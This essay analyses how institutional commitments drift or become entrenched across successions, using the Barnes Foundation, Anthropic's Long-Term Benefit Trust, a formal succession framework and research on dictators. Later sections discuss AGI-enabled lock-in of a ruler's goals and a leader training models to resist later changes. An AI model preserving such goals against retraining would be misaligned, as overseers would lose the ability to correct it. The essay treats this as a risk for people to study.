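Drift often starts with the choice of successor. A chief executive has reason to prefer a deputy who won't reopen old decisions, and a board in a hurry may take whoever is available and acceptable to investors. Trustees who fill their own vacancies tend to pick people they know. Directors and shareholders can amend a charter one clause at a time. Developers also rewrite their model specifications. Because they use existing models to help train new ones, a slight error in how one model applies the specification can pass to the next.

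Suppose each transfer of control preserves 90% of a commitment, such as a willingness to delay a profitable release for safety reasons. After ten transfers, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) is left, even though each successor gave up only a tenth of what they inherited. About 90% would remain if each transfer preserved 99%, and about 11% if each preserved 80%. This is only an illustration, since nobody can measure a commitment so precisely.

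Changes add up like this only if most of them go in the same direction. Ten equal steps in one direction take an institution ten steps from where it started, but if each step is equally likely to go forward or back, it typically ends up about three steps away. Competition and investors push AI companies fairly steadily toward faster releases and higher revenue, though accidents, lawsuits and public anger sometimes push them back.

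Specifications can drift faster than leadership because developers revise them more often. OpenAI revised its Model Spec twice in the ten months after October 2025, and at that pace it would make ten revisions in about four years. Many revisions presumably don't weaken any commitments, and some may strengthen them.

An organization can drift without changing leaders. When OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, it said it would not need to generate a financial return. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a capped return, and in 2025 it removed the caps. Altman, who helped found OpenAI, was its chief executive for both changes. The company defends them by saying that its mission stayed the same and that it could not pursue the mission without the money.

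### The Barnes Foundation

A Philadelphia art foundation changed in this way over several generations. Albert Barnes founded it in 1922 to teach ordinary people about art using his own collection. His rules restricted public visits, banned loans and required the paintings to stay where they hung when he died. He also gave Lincoln University, a historically Black university nearby, the right to nominate four of the five trustees.

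Barnes died in 1951. After a legal challenge by the state, the foundation began admitting the general public for part of the week in 1961. By the early 1990s Lincoln's nominees held most of the seats, and a court let them send paintings on a world tour to pay for repairs. In 2002 the foundation, now short of money, asked to move the collection to central Philadelphia. A judge approved the move in 2004, along with a larger board of 15, of whom Lincoln would nominate only five. The new gallery opened in 2012.

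A court approved the tour and the move, so the trustees broke no rule. Supporters of the move argued that it saved the foundation and let far more people see the art. Critics replied that Barnes had founded a school, and that his trustees had turned it into the sort of museum he despised. The new building reproduces the old rooms and the original arrangement of the paintings, but people still disagree about whether it serves Barnes's purpose.

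Barnes's strictness may have contributed to this outcome. His rules limited how the foundation could raise and invest money, and its financial trouble then became the reason given for a much bigger change. We can't tell from one famous case how often foundations drift, and those that keep to their purpose attract less attention.

### Turnover on Anthropic's trust

Nine people had served on the trust by late October 2026, about three years after Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced it.

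| Trustee | Field | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Global health | 2023 | Still serving |
| Kanika Bahl | Global health and poverty | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Charities in the effective altruism movement | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 | April 2024 |
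| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysics | October 2026 | Still serving |

Only Shah remains from the first five trustees. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise Anthropic wants in its trustees. But *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) names four people serving in October, none of whom made a career in that field. The three directors the trust had elected by then were a co-founder of Netflix, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

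This clearly shows turnover, but it is weak evidence of drift. The trust's stated purpose hasn't changed, and a company worth more than a trillion dollars may need overseers who understand economics and national security. Outsiders also can't check the trustees' decisions against the trust agreement unless Anthropic publishes it.

Some of the turnover came from efforts to keep the trustees independent. Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to work for the US government's AI safety institute. Strict conflict rules protect each trustee's judgment, but they also create more vacancies, which give the group more chances to change.

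Cuéllar left the trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Anthropic said the trust would choose his replacement by its normal process. Nothing suggests he was lenient as a trustee, but if trustees can move straight into senior jobs at the company, future ones may hesitate to annoy the people who could hire them. Anthropic could bar trustees from taking such jobs for two years after they leave, although this might put off some good candidates.

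### When a changed system still counts as the same one

An argument like the one over the Barnes paintings can arise with AI. Suppose a developer promises a regulator that a model will stay honest under pressure, then retrains it, copies it and uses it to train a smaller one. Someone has to decide which of the resulting systems the promise covers.

The mathematical paper *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, November 2026) treats a system's history as a series of versions linked by modifications such as retraining and copying. A characteristic of one version may have zero, one, or several compatible descendants in the next. Shkrob calls the characteristic dead if it has no descendant at some stage, preserved if it has exactly one at every stage, and diluted if it always has at least one but sometimes several.

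Deciding which descendant inherits an obligation is a separate matter. Shkrob distinguishes the property people care about, such as honesty, from the measurable feature they track instead. At the Barnes, the arrangement of the paintings was such a stand-in, and it survived the move whether or not the purpose did. There must also be a rule for recognizing a successor and someone to apply it.

In one of Shkrob's examples, two copies replace an AI agent that held delegated authority, and only one of them can use that authority. If the description of the system treats the copies as interchangeable, no rule based on that description alone can choose between them. Somebody has to add a fact from outside the description, such as a deployment record that names one copy. Shkrob compares this to choosing "the" square root of −1, since there are two, *i* and −*i*, and swapping them leaves the algebra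 of real numbers unchanged.

Because of the same separation, a copy can inherit the authority without keeping the honesty that justified it. Obligations therefore pass to a changed system because people have agreed on a rule for transferring them, and they should agree on that rule before anyone copies or retrains the model. Shkrob doesn't propose such a rule, and whether a retrained model is still honest has to be tested.

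The framework also doesn't detect drift by itself. If each version is a compatible successor of the one before, the tenth counts as a successor of the first. In the 90% illustration, auditors who required each version to keep 85% of the previous version's commitment would approve all ten. If they instead required 80% of the original commitment, they would reject the third version, which keeps about 73%. Shkrob's framework can represent this stricter test only if its users record how much of the original commitment is left at each stage.

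A developer could keep a working copy of the original model and run the same tests on it and each new version. This would make drift easier to see, but corrections of the original model's mistakes would also show up as drift.

### Rulers who might never be replaced

A tyrant could also use an unchanging original to keep successors in line. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered whether a totalitarian government, which tries to control almost every part of life, could last indefinitely. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, but the Soviet Union and China became less brutal from within after Stalin and Mao died. In an earlier extract in Econlib (2005), he wrote that "succession is the key to longevity". A totalitarian state that has to compete with freer countries can't completely shield its future leaders from those countries' influence, and some of those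 leaders stop believing in the system.

A totalitarian world government wouldn't face that comparison. In a passage reprinted in Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that one will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he acknowledged that this involved guesswork. He worried that people who want a world government to manage other global risks could help bring about a totalitarian one.

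AI might remove the need for human successors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human mental work) would make it possible to preserve detailed goals exactly. Institutions run by such AI could pursue those goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

Human successors learn a ruler's aims second-hand and have aims of their own. Computers can store an exact record in many places and repair errors by comparing the copies. If three copies each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a particular error between checks, the chance that a majority have it is about three in a million. AI officials wouldn't grow old, and the system could replace any official with a fresh copy if its behavior changed. In the 90% illustration, if engineers restored all ten successors from the original,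 the tenth would still have the whole commitment.

This argument is about technical feasibility, not likelihood. Storing a goal is much easier than building AI that applies it faithfully in situations the ruler never imagined. Developers can't yet do this reliably. In OpenAI's own tests, its recent models departed from its specification in more than a tenth of the simple conversations. The ruler would also need to hold off every rival, including foreign ones. Holden Karnofsky called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*, a Cold Takes essay written before the 2022 paper. That paper worked out the idea in more detail, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years.

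If the argument is right, a rule that prevents every succession crisis could do great harm under a bad ruler, because it might also remove the chances for things to improve.

### Do successions make things better?

A tyrant's fall often leads to something just as bad. *Be careful what you wish for* (2026) reports that only 20% of the autocratic leaders who fell between 1950 and 2012 gave way to democracy, while most of the others gave way to new dictators. The struggle after Lenin's death brought Stalin to power.

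Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that most regimes also survive a ruler's death in office. This doesn't refute Caplan's argument, which is about how harshly a regime rules. The Communist Party stayed in power after Stalin died in March 1953, yet it released more than a million prisoners within months. A study that counts only changes of regime would miss this easing of repression.

To separate the effect of a leader's death from the conditions that led to it, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed (*Hit or Miss?*, 2009). Luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after a successful attempt on an autocrat than after a failed one, which supports the idea that a leader's death creates an opening. But only 59 of the 298 attempts in their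 data killed the leader, some of the victims were democrats, and an assassination may affect a country differently from a death by illness.

North Korea's successions in 1994 and 2011 did not lead to lasting liberalization. Caplan's explanation may partly apply here, because the ruling family has kept most of the country unusually isolated. But Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, and that exposure evidently wasn't enough to lead him to liberalize the country in a lasting way.

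Succession can bring improvement without a crisis. Soviet leaders chose Mikhail Gorbachev within about a day of his predecessor's death in 1985, and he later loosened censorship and allowed contested elections. Such improvement depends on the new leader being free to do things differently. An orderly succession rule can preserve that freedom, unless it lets the old leader choose someone who will change nothing.

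Whether regular changes of ruler are worthwhile also depends on who is in charge now. Suppose that at each succession, a bad ruler has a 0.2 probability of being replaced by a good one, and a good ruler has a 0.1 probability of being replaced by a bad one. In the long run, rulers will be good two thirds of the time (0.2/(0.2 + 0.1)). A permanent ruler would be the better bet only if the chance that this person was good and would stay good were higher than that. The numbers are invented, and the example omits the damage that a violent succession can do. But many founders would probably rate their own chance above two thirds, so someone else should make that judgment.

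Courts, customers and competitors limit an AI company's leaders, so the company is not a tyranny. The nearest equivalent would be a leader who trained models to protect the leader's own goals against later changes. Anthropic's constitution works against this by instructing Claude not to resist retraining. The same instruction also lets later leaders train away the founders' commitments.

### Devices meant to prevent both

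Charters can include several devices against drift and entrenchment, but each one has a cost.

| Device | What it reduces | What it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Term limits | Entrenchment of a person | Drift, because there are more handovers |
| Sunset clauses | Entrenchment of an outdated rule or power | Drift, if a protective rule expires |
| Supermajorities for amendments | Drift through changes to the charter | Entrenchment of mistakes, and of anyone able to block a change |
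| Outside appointment of some trustees | Entrenchment of a group that chooses its own members, and the drift that can follow | Drift toward the appointing body's interests |
| Scheduled review | Both, if reviewers compare the present with the original purpose | Drift, if each review becomes a chance to weaken the rules |

Over 40 years, control changes hands twice if each leader serves 20 years, and eight times if each is limited to five. If each handover keeps 90% of a commitment, 81% is left after two handovers and 43% after eight. Staggered terms may reduce the loss on a board, because most members stay while one newcomer learns the job. Governors of the US Federal Reserve, for example, have staggered 14-year terms and can't be reappointed after a full one.

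The yearly renewals on Anthropic's trust give trustees a reason to stay on good terms with one another, but don't guarantee that anyone will ever leave. A single longer term would make each trustee more independent, but would also make an unsuitable one harder to remove.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. Congress gave the first Bank of the United States a 20-year charter in 1791. In 1811 the Senate split evenly on renewal, the vice president broke the tie by voting against it, and the bank closed. The government then struggled to pay for the War of 1812, and Congress chartered a second bank in 1816. The clause had kept the first bank from becoming permanent, but it also let a single vote close an institution that Congress soon decided to replace.

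One way to limit that danger is to let rules that grant power expire, and to keep rules that restrain power until people vote to repeal them. A founder's extra votes would then lapse unless shareholders renewed them, while a safety committee's right to stop a release would continue. Some rules are hard to classify because they do both. Anthropic's trust, for example, restrains the founders but also gives its trustees power over the board.

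Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, but the majority they need grows over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this power as a failsafe against the trustees. The rising threshold reflects both accumulated experience and the greater need for commitment as the technology becomes more powerful.

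The rule therefore mainly prevents the trustees from entrenching themselves at first, and later mainly prevents shareholders from changing the mission. Blocking a change would take more than a third of the votes if the threshold were two thirds, but only more than 15% if it were 85%. The drawback is that the trust, which Anthropic regards as a modest experiment, becomes harder to correct just as people learn what is wrong with it.

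An amendment process can be slow without requiring a huge majority. Sweden's parliament normally changes the constitution by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. A company could require two votes a year apart, with new trustees or directors joining before the second. This would stop a sudden capture and give opponents time to organize, but a patient majority could still change the company's purpose.

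Having an outside body appoint some trustees addresses the problem of a group that chooses its own members. Anthropic's trustees consult the company when they choose new members, according to Anthropic (2026), so the company has some influence over who oversees it. If an outside body filled two of the five seats, the other three trustees could outvote its appointees, but if it filled three, it would control the trust. It might be better to give outsiders two seats and require four votes for major decisions, so that together they could block a decision but not impose one.

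But the outside body may have its own interests. Barnes gave most of his board's seats to a university, and its nominees asked for the tour he would have forbidden. Giving one seat to a scientific academy and another to a retired judges' association would make capture harder than giving both to one institution. Letting the government appoint trustees would give officials influence over a company that may sometimes need to refuse them.

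Scheduled reviews are the mildest of these devices, because a review by itself changes nothing. Anthropic (2026) has begun publishing an annual *Public Benefit Report*. The company assesses its progress under five headings, and the trust adds closing comments. Two headings cover AI safety, and the other three cover democracy, prosperity and sharing AI's benefits. The company chose the headings, so it could gradually redefine success without amending its charter. Independent reviewers could prevent this by judging every report against the first year's headings as well as the current ones.

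A review can also give people who want weaker rules a chance to get them. New York limits this danger by asking its voters every 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. The constitution is left alone unless they say yes, and they said no in 1997 and 2017. Twenty years would be far too long for an AI company, but a review every two years could work the same way. The existing rules would stay in force unless the reviewers recommended a change and a separate body approved it.
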